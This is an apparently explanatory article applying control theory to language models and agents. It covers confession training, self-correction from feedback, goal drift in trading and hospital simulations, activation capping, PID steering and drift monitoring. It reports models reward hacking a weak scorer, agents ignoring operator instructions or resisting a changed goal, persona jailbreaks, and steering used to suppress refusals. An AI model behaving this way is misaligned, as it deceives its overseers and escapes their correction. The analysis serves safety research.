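Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of 4.4%, which is the chance that the model breaks its instructions and fails to confess. The miss rate, or the share of violations it fails to confess, depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model did so in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. The text of the announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Violations are probably rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, which would make a larger share of confessions false even if the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

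OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to work best on violations that the model can recognise. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak scoring model that it could exploit. The model learned to cheat on its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. Admitting the cheating was apparently easier than inventing a convincing denial. This may not hold for violations that the scoring model can't detect, because the scoring model would have to check the answer to verify a confession of "no violations".

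## What models do with correct feedback

Better error detection may not be enough for a model to correct itself. Control theorists distinguish observability, which depends on the readings, from controllability, which is whether any sequence of commands could bring the plant (the system being controlled) to the target. For example, a perfect thermometer won't warm a room if the furnace is broken. A language model that revises its own text is both controller and plant, and it might be unable to fix its errors even when given a complete and correct list of them.

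Earlier research mostly found the fault in the sensor. In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was generating the feedback. Self-correction worked well on tasks with reliable external feedback, but they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone could make it work on general tasks. They classed experiments that used the right answers to guide the revision as unrealistic, because nobody has those answers in real use. That is a fair objection to using such a loop in a product, but the same experiments are a good way to test the reviser separately from the sensor.

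*RefineBench* (2025) supports the survey's conclusion with 1,000 problems in 11 domains, where each answer is graded against a checklist. Most models gained little from five turns of unaided revision but improved a lot when they received feedback. Without the checklist, they struggled to identify which item needed work, and reasoning models kept fixing only the aspects they had addressed at first.

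### Filtering and correcting

A good verifier can raise accuracy even if the model doesn't use its feedback. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 three kinds of problem that a program can check exactly: arithmetic puzzles, colouring the points of a graph so that no neighbours match, and planning how to stack blocks. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it rejected so many valid solutions that performance fell on almost all the tasks. Performance rose substantially with a sound verifier, meaning one that never misjudges an answer.

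However, the amount of detail in the sound verifier's feedback often made no difference. The researchers then removed the feedback and asked the original question again, with no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain.

If each fresh attempt has a 10% chance of success, fifteen independent attempts will include a right answer 79% of the time, and a sound verifier will pick it out. This is filtering rather than correction, because the attempts don't get closer to the target. To show that a model uses feedback, an experiment has to either compare its results with those of blind retries and find them better, or examine the revisions themselves.

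### Feedback from an answer key

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models much more detailed feedback. When a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained which step had failed and how to fix it. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full worked solution, but a filter hid the final answer from the model being tested. The model saw all its earlier attempts with the feedback on them, and could try again up to ten times.

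Here, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 problems (73.3%) from a 2024 maths contest, AIME, when it received detailed comments, and 14 (46.7%) when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Detail may have helped here, unlike in Stechly and colleagues' study, because the comments drew on a worked solution and could supply part of the method.

Still, the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. Even the best fell short by 15–25% on AIME and 3–8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the dataset, to a failure to use good feedback, and human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

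The researchers call this resistance, but some of it may be inability. No model scored above 20% on multiplication with hexadecimal rules, and pointing out the wrong step won't help much if a model can't do the arithmetic. But inability doesn't explain the GPQA failures well, because a model could reach the right option by its fourth attempt just by eliminating the rejected ones, without any scientific knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. When the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time.

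The answer key can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout says that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, receives a long comment that names no other crop, and answers wheat again. Wheat would also be the answer in many histories of the Green Revolution.

The researchers also tested whether confidence predicts resistance to feedback, by sampling 50 answers to each question and measuring how much they varied. Feedback fixed almost none of the errors on questions where the answers hardly varied, compared with 40% to 80% where they varied more. This fits Okutomi's suggestion that some confident errors are stable. But the researchers took the samples with the feedback already in the prompt, so low variation on a wrong answer is partly a result of the feedback having failed. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any already rejected raised accuracy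 but did not close the gap.

Stronger models seem to make better use of feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback on naturalistic cases raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more percentage points, but feedback resolved only 36% of the issues it had left unresolved, compared with 63% for the large model.

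### A checker that reports everything

In all of these experiments with detailed comments, a vague or incomplete comment could still have caused a failure. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using a fixed program as the sensor.

Suppose the task is to write exactly 120 words and include four given phrases. The model writes 131 words and leaves out one phrase. A program reports both word counts, that 11 words must be deleted, and which phrase is missing. The same rules produce this report and decide whether a draft succeeds, so the measured deviation is the true deviation. The model then writes a new version using the report, its draft, and any earlier drafts and reports. The loop stops after eight revisions or at the first draft that meets every condition, so it can't go on to spoil a correct draft.

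The researchers tested 19 models on three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each kind. Exact-length tasks are like the example. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes in particular positions. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence. The table shows the share of cases that each of seven models solved within eight revisions.

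| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

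The paper's title describes most of these models well, but not the two strongest, for which exact feedback was almost always enough for control. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 3 of its 1,440 cases and Claude Opus 5 on about 15.

Even with correct feedback, models needed several revisions. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met every condition in 5.2% of its first drafts. The total rose to only 32.4% after one revision, although the feedback stated exactly how many words to add or delete, and then to 63.0%, 84.3% and 96.0% after the next three. Nine blind attempts, each with a 5.2% chance, would have produced a success only about 38% of the time, so the model was clearly using the feedback. Its success rate also increased with each revision, from 29% of the remaining failures fixed in the first to 75% in the fourth. Unaided revision tends to slow down as the easy errors run out, but here each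 revision probably left a smaller and easier correction to make.

Model size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, did much better on exact length than Qwen3 32B. To check whether Llama just wrote better first drafts, the researchers gave pairs of models the same drafts to revise. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%, so the difference between them lay almost entirely in how they revised.

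### The gain of a language model

Exact-length tasks also let researchers measure gain directly, where gain is the size of the correction per unit of measured deviation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took fixed drafts, varied the target length so that the feedback was to add or cut between 1 and 50 words, and recorded how the word count changed. A model told to add 20 words has a gain of 0.5 if it adds 10 and 1.5 if it adds 30.

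Unlike a thermostat with a fixed k, these models did not respond in proportion to the deviation. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words and added too few. Several models had a dead zone, a range of requests that produced almost no change. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every tested request from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. A draft in that range tends to stay the same length even after repeated correction requests. The loop can therefore settle at a wrong fixed point even with a perfect sensor, but in this case the display shows the error, so anyone watching can see that the loop has failed.

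Instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed these responses in different ways.

| Model | Edits in the right direction | Edits that increased the error | No change in word count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B before instruction training | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
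| Qwen3 8B after | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

(The rows can add up to more than 100% because an edit in the right direction can overshoot enough to increase the error.) Llama learned to make corrections. Qwen made far fewer harmful edits, but it also left the length unchanged more often, and the share of its edits in the right direction rose by only about 8 points.

The untrained Llama gives the clearest example of the difference between observing an error and correcting it. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state just before an edit whether the draft was too long or too short 90.1% of the time, but only 30.7% of the model's edits in the response test went in the right direction. The information was there because the feedback report had just supplied it, and its presence doesn't show that the model used it. But it does make it hard to blame the poor edits on feedback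 that never reached the model.

The response curves describe a model's behaviour only roughly. Gemma 2 9B's median edit was close to the requested change in both directions, yet the model solved only 29.6% of exact-length cases. Individual edits varied around the median, and success required the exact count along with all the phrases. When the researchers used each model's curve to predict its edits in the main experiment, the average error was 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all the models. For six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change would have been more accurate than using the model's own curve.

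### Repeated drafts

When a loop failed, the model had usually repeated itself word for word, in 85% of exact-length failures, 79% of lexical failures and 90% of compositional failures. In each group, about half or more of the failures ended at a fixed point, with three identical drafts in a row. Another 8% to 14% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts, much like the simple loop with a gain of 2.

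The smaller models always chose the most likely next word, but this doesn't seem to explain the repetition. Adding randomness on a sample of 60 cases hardly changed how often Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B succeeded, and Qwen3 14B did slightly worse. Allowing more revisions rarely helped either. Of 144 failed cases that ran on to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's.

Repeated revisions are a useful warning sign of further failure. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower if all the earlier revisions had been repeats than if none had. An otherwise even chance of success would drop to about 4%. The estimate accounts for the size of the current error and the model, but the association doesn't show that repetition causes failure.

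Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the earlier dialogue was one cause of the repetition. They took 203 exact-length cases in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself, and continued each one twice from the same draft and report, once with the history and once without. Deleting the history increased how often the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Llama's improvement amounts to nine more successes in 83 cases, and one of the paper's two statistical analyses does not rule out chance.

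With three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, the effect of deleting the conversation history ranged from much less repetition to much more, and final success again changed little in nearly every comparison. Some of the increase in repetition came from the test's design. If a model's first revision repeats its first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that led to the repeat, and the models produced the same text again in 199 of 209 such cases. When a loop repeats itself, handing the task to another model would probably work better than clearing the conversation, given how much the choice of reviser mattered when the drafts were the same.

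### Targets that no program can check

Jiang, Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with fixed, checkable targets. Even on these tasks, the checker tests only part of what a user would want. When the researchers also required the final text to keep every named entity from the draft, Qwen3.7 Plus's success rate on the exact-length task fell from 42.9% to 31.3%.

Most of the targets that matter in alignment, such as honesty or not manipulating the user, are much harder to check than a word count. No program can list every way in which a reply is misleading, and the operator of the pharmacy assistant would struggle to list every way in which a reply breaks even the rule against suggesting a dose. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that, for the strongest models, the sensor will often be the weaker part of the loop. A reviser that removes every reported violation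 would presumably also act on false reports, just as raising a thermostat's gain can take the room further from the right temperature when the thermometer is biased. GPT-4, a much weaker reviser, already lost valid solutions because of false alarms from its own checks.

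## Keeping an agent's behaviour near a reference over time

Unlike a draft under revision, an agent that serves customers or manages a fund has to stay near its target for as long as it runs. Behavioural drift is a gradual movement away from that target over many turns or actions, so one bad reply followed by a normal one is an error but not drift.

### What counts as the reference

Researchers measure drift against several different references, so the same behaviour can count as drift in one study and not in another. The most direct reference is the operator's written goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents in a simulated stock-trading job would keep to their goal when other goals competed with it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reused the simulation with newer models. The agent manages a fund and has to either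 maximise profit or minimise emissions, and it can't do both. Its drift at step t is

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5·(S − M)/B

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and B is the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Uninvested money counts half. An agent with 60% of its budget in the right stocks and the rest in cash therefore scores 0.2, the same as one with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones.

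The reference can also be another model. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and the model under test the same conversation and compared the probabilities they assigned to each next word. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the probabilities match and grows as the tested model assigns more probability to words that are unlikely under GPT-4.1.

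The reference can also be the system's own normal behaviour. The Agent Behavioral Contracts framework compares an agent's recent actions with those in an earlier session. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state with its average state when it acts as an ordinary assistant.

None of these is standard. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of testing methods for military agents, concludes that testers still lack a criterion for goal drift.

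### Drift in long agent runs

All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift more under pressure and in long tasks that required them to adapt. They seemed to drift partly because they became more likely to copy patterns in their context as it grew longer.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit and sent them messages about matters such as contaminated groundwater. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models hardly did.

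The newer models did worse when they inherited a run that had already drifted. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for 30 steps, then another model, which could see the whole history, took over for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An operator could create this situation by switching to a better model halfway through a job.

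In another test, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. When GPT-4o-mini ran the task until 10 steps after the switch, most of the models that took over corrected only their new investments. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones, although their instructions were to use the whole budget.

An obedience test did not predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B followed the operator's goal more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash when a user message directly contradicted it, but Qwen was more prone to drift in several of the other tests. The study used only 10 runs per trading experiment, and the right action was always fairly clear. The newest models tested date from 2025.

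In the 847 workflows simulated in *Agent Drift* (2026), drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. Both results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation, so neither shows how often deployed agents drift.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level. In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points with a formal tone. Over eight turns, they received requests that conflicted with these rules, such as a request to add a personal anecdote. In the other experiment, models played customers in simulated retail and airline conversations. In both, the models' divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated within a band instead of growing steadily.

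A stable level isn't necessarily good. A judge model scored the simulated customers' replies between 2.7 and 2.9 on average, on a scale where 5 means perfectly aligned. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 raised the scores to between 3.3 and 3.4 and cut average divergence by 6% to 12%.

To estimate where drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the turn-by-turn changes:

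D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

This is the loop with a constant push, where a replaces d and −b replaces the gain k, so the resting level is −a/b. The estimates below are on the rewriting task's scale.

| Model | Reminders | Implied gain (−b) | Estimated resting divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 1.43 | 20.4 |
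| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 2.44 | 17.6 |

The paper reports a consistent downward shift with reminders, but the larger model's resting level rose. The smaller model's resting level fell, but its implied gain was above 2, so under the fitted equation the loop would swing more and more widely instead of settling at that level.

The gains close to 1 can arise without any pull towards a resting level. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, the fitted gain would be about 1, and the line would explain about half of the variation. For the larger model without reminders, the gain was 1.05 and the line explained 49% of the variation. The data therefore suggest that divergence did not build up over eight turns, but not that anything corrected it.

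Lu and colleagues found something similar inside the models. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal state in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. In these conversations, a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

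That would let a conversation recover when the subject changes. An agent with a portfolio differs because it still holds its earlier purchases at the next step.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent this movement by changing the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state. They first had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles. For each role, they recorded the activations over 1,200 answers and averaged those from answers that fitted the role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the roles. Evaluators and reviewers lie towards the assistant end of the axis, and bards and ghosts lie towards the other.

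A model's position on the axis is only a rough guide to its behaviour. In one test, the researchers measured the position after a role-playing turn and then made a harmful request. Models further from the assistant end complied more often, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon role led to more harmful replies.

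The intervention, called activation capping, sets a floor on the position:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the floor. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. At a position of 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. At a position of 7, the minimum is 0, so the rule changes nothing. In control terms, the gain is 1 below the floor and 0 above it.

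The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama. It worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor set at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded earlier. That floor is close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so capping probably alters many ordinary replies as well as drifted ones.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that try to break a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. They also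 checked the settings on individual conversations, including one in which Llama had drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where the floor likely has a drawback. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant end, so a floor that keeps a model from taking on a demon persona might also make it worse at writing a demon character.

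### PID steering

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies a PID controller, a standard industrial controller, to activations. It combines proportional and integral corrections with a derivative term, which responds to the latest change in the error and helps to limit overshoot.

The steps of this loop are network layers, not conversation turns. A language model passes its activations through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. To reduce toxic language, for example, the researchers need one set of examples with the unwanted behaviour and another with the desired behaviour. The error r(k) is the difference between the average activations of the two sets at layer k. The correction is

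u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + Kd·(r(k) − r(k−1))

where Kp, Ki and Kd are the three gains. The researchers add the correction to the activations of the unwanted set, run the next layer, and measure the remaining difference. Suppose the error is a single number that goes 4, 3, 2 over three layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The third correction is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65, whereas a proportional controller would apply only 2.

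Nguyen and colleagues show that several earlier steering methods amount to proportional control, which leaves a steady-state offset. Adding an integral term removes the part of the offset that changing the activations can counteract. The rest remains, however large the accumulated error becomes.

The table compares PID steering with a proportional method, Mean-AcT, on 1,000 prompts. MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

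| Model | Steering | Toxic output, by classifier | Toxic output, by judge model | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Proportional | 0.68% | 3.23% | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Proportional | 1.21% | 5.09% | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | PID | 0.72% | 4.36% | 64.5 |

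Proportional steering accounts for most of the improvement. The extra gain from PID on Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper reports roughly eightfold reductions by both measures, but its figures for the judge model show 4.6-fold and 3.4-fold reductions.

The same method works just as well in the opposite direction. With refusals suppressed this way, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 94.9% of the time.

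PID steering is also an open loop in use, like the heater on a timer, although its name suggests feedback. The researchers measure the error on training examples, then apply the resulting vectors to new text without measuring the live conversation. This may make drift less likely, but it would not respond if an assistant had drifted by its two-hundredth message.

### Behavioral contracts

Both methods need access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Agent Behavioral Contracts, the framework behind the drift equation with α and γ, works from outside the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues set out its rules in full.

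A contract contains hard and soft rules. The pharmacy assistant might have a hard rule never to suggest a dose and a soft rule to keep replies short. A single hard violation breaches the contract. A soft violation triggers a corrective action and is allowed if compliance returns to an acceptable level within a set number of turns, called the recovery window. Because agents behave randomly, the guarantee is probabilistic. The agent must obey every hard rule in at least a chosen share of sessions, and it must recover from every soft violation within the window in at least the same share.

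This guarantee still allows frequent bad behaviour. Suppose the recovery window is two turns, and the assistant keeps writing two rambling replies followed by one short one. Each lapse ends within the window, so the assistant meets the recovery condition even though it breaks the rule in two thirds of its replies.

The framework therefore also needs a measure of behaviour over time, its drift score:

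D = 0.6·(1 − C) + 0.4·J

C is the weighted share of constraints that the agent satisfies. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent mix of actions, P, and the mix in a reference session, Q. It is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2. With base-2 logarithms, J is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common. An operator can change the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

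Suppose the assistant has ten rules of equal weight. In the reference session, 70% of its actions were looking up opening hours, 20% looking up orders, and 10% passing a customer to a pharmacist. In a later session, it breaks one rule, and the mix changes to 50%, 20% and 30%. Non-compliance is 0.1, J is about 0.05, and the drift score is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The table adds two cases.

| What the assistant does | Rules followed | Action mix | J | Drift score |
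| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks one rule and passes on more customers | 9 of 10 | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Suggests doses, with its usual mix of actions | 9 of 10 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Passes most customers on after a drug recall | 10 of 10 | 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The separate check on hard rules would catch the suggested doses. But by drift score alone, the assistant that gives medical advice looks much closer to normal than the one that responds sensibly to a recall.

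### When the reference is wrong

The recall shows how a drift score can penalise an appropriate change. If the baseline is faulty, the score can also favour a fault over its repair. Suppose a broken link had stopped the assistant from passing anyone to a pharmacist during the reference session, and no written rule covered this. The reference mix is then 80%, 20% and 0%. An assistant with the same broken link scores 0, while a repaired one that passes on 10% of customers scores about 0.02. The difference is small, but a controller that acted on it would push the assistant back towards the fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues require the reference session to be compliant, but an agent can comply with every written rule and still have a fault that no rule covers.

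A reference model has the same limitation. If GPT-4.1 and the model under test drift from the user's goal in the same way, the divergence between them stays low.

Sometimes the goal itself is questionable. Menon and colleagues' second environment is a hospital emergency room, where the operator tells the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients push it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the share of possible queue-ordering mistakes that the agent makes, judged by the insurance rule, so an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front scores worse. Most of the newer models stayed close to the rule, as instructed, but few people would want a hospital to return a drifted agent to it.

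*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes less extreme cases. Coding agents increasingly broke their operator's instructions when pressured with appeals to values such as privacy or security. An agent might be right to refuse an instruction to write passwords to a public log. But an attacker could also plant an appeal to security in a file to make an agent ignore its operator, and the drift would look the same from outside.

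The operator may also change the target. In another trading test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal and kept to the old one. An agent that strongly resists drift could be hard to redirect for the same reason.

A high drift score is therefore a reason to investigate. Somebody then has to decide whether to restore the agent's old behaviour or recalibrate the reference.

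### Actions that cannot be undone

Returning an agent to the right reference may not repair the damage it did while drifting. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent has done between the start of drift and its discovery. The reference is a set of valid ways to complete the task, so an agent can look things up in a different order without counting as drifted. Drift begins when the agent's actions no longer fit any of these ways.

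They distinguish read operations, which leave the outside world unchanged, from write operations, such as sending an email or transferring money. A write is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the operations and information it has at the time of recovery. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's address without saving the old one. The database still has an edit function, but the change is irreversible because the agent no longer has the old address.

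The right response depends on what the agent did and why:

- If it only read data and the cause was a passing mistake, the system can restore the conversation to a point before the drift and try again.
- If it only read data but the cause is still there, such as a malicious email in the inbox, the new attempt also needs a record of what went wrong.
- If it wrote anything, restoring the conversation is not enough, because this doesn't change the outside world.

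A small language model carries out the diagnosis by working backwards through the agent's steps, classifying each one as on or off task, until it finds several on-task steps in a row. It also lists any writes and looks up whether each is reversible. The current system rolls back only if the agent made no writes. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person, even if the writes are reversible.

The method depends on another program to report roughly where the drift began. It also assumes that every later step is off task, although the paper explains that a drifting agent may return to its task for a while and then drift again. In that case, the backward search could stop at the on-task steps and miss an earlier write.

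The simple loop shows why convergence is a poor measure of safety when harm is permanent. Suppose a deviation of 8 halves at every step, and each unit of deviation causes one unit of permanent harm per step. The total harm is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., which approaches 16. A gain of 1 removes the deviation in one step, but 8 units of harm have already occurred. If a constant push holds the agent at a small offset, the harm keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

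Drift is hard to detect early because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The paper trains a second agent to detect and correct drift during the task, since much of the work may already be done by the time of a final check. Even a good supervisor of this kind could miss the first harmful write.

For irreversible actions, the check therefore has to come before the action. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) notes that a person can review and allow a legitimate action that a system wrongly blocked, but if the system wrongly permits a harmful one, the money or data may be gone. The pharmacy could let its assistant look up orders freely but hold any change to a prescription until a pharmacist approves it, even if the assistant reliably returns to its instructions afterwards.

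## Loops that adjust the model itself

Some loops automatically adjust a system by changing its thresholds, retraining its parameters or rewriting its code. The source of the error signal matters a great deal. Some loops compare predictions with later outcomes, while others use only the model's own confidence.

### Adjusting a threshold from outcomes

Suppose a pharmacy's model predicts how long each delivery will take, with a range that should contain the true time in 90% of cases. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of recent predictions were within 10 minutes of the true time, the range extends 10 minutes on either side of the next prediction. This works while new deliveries resemble old ones. If roadworks make the errors larger, more than 10% of deliveries will fall outside a range of the old width.

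Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a feedback loop. Let a(t) be the current setting, which makes the range wide enough to have covered a share 1 − a(t) of past cases. After each outcome, the loop updates it:

a(t+1) = a(t) + k·(m − miss(t))

Here m is the target miss rate, miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and k is the step size. (In the paper, m is α and k is γ.) With m = 0.1 and k = 0.05, each hit adds 0.005 to the setting and each miss subtracts 0.045.

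| Delivery | Setting a(t) | Share of past cases covered | Outcome | Next setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Inside | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Outside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Outside | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Outside | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinite range | Inside | −0.025 |

When the setting is below zero, the rule gives an infinitely wide range, which can't miss. The pharmacy would get six of these useless ranges in a row before the setting climbed back to zero. Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step, 0.005. With that step, a setting of 0.1 would take 23 consecutive misses to fall below zero.

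The setting is a running total of deviations, so this is integral action. It can never go far below 0 or above 1, because at either extreme the next outcome is certain and pushes it back. If the total stays bounded, the average deviation has to shrink. Over T predictions,

|actual miss rate − m| ≤ (max{a(1), 1 − a(1)} + k)/(k·T)

With m and a(1) at 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the bound allows any miss rate up to 28.1%, but after 10,000 it allows only rates between 8.2% and 11.8%. The bound holds however the data change.

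Gibbs and Candès also analyze a simplified case where the best setting stays fixed. Each step multiplies the average gap by 1 − c·k, where k is the step size and c is how strongly the miss rate responds to the setting. This is the thermostat equation with a gain of c·k. A larger step size makes the method adapt faster but makes the ranges less steady.

In tests on stock volatility forecasts for 12 companies, a fixed setting clearly failed on four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive setting performed well on all 12.

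The guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. A system that gave an infinite range nine times and an empty range the tenth would be right exactly 90% of the time. The pharmacy's model could also cover nearly every city delivery and miss most rural ones.

Recently, researchers have mostly tried to make the loop faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises the model's past predictions as new data arrive, so that the stored errors reflect current conditions. In two simulations with a 90% target, the method's ranges covered 90.5% and 90.3% of outcomes and were 25% and 16% narrower than those of the narrowest competing method.

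*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses coverage to detect changes in the data. If a threshold that covered 90% of outcomes starts to cover 75%, the data have probably shifted. The method looks for the largest deviation in coverage rather than measuring from a single starting date, because periods of high and low coverage can cancel out and hide a shift that swings back and forth. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies Gibbs and Candès's update to safety analysis based on world models, which predict the results of actions.

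### Adjusting a model from its own confidence

All these methods need to observe the outcome. A camera that classifies road signs in fog may never receive the right answers. Test-time adaptation adjusts such a model during use, without labels. *Tent* (2020), an influential early method, makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p(c)·log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain.

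With two classes, this turns out to be positive feedback. Let p be the probability of the first class and z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p is above one half. A step of size η that reduces entropy changes z to

z + η·p·(1 − p)·z

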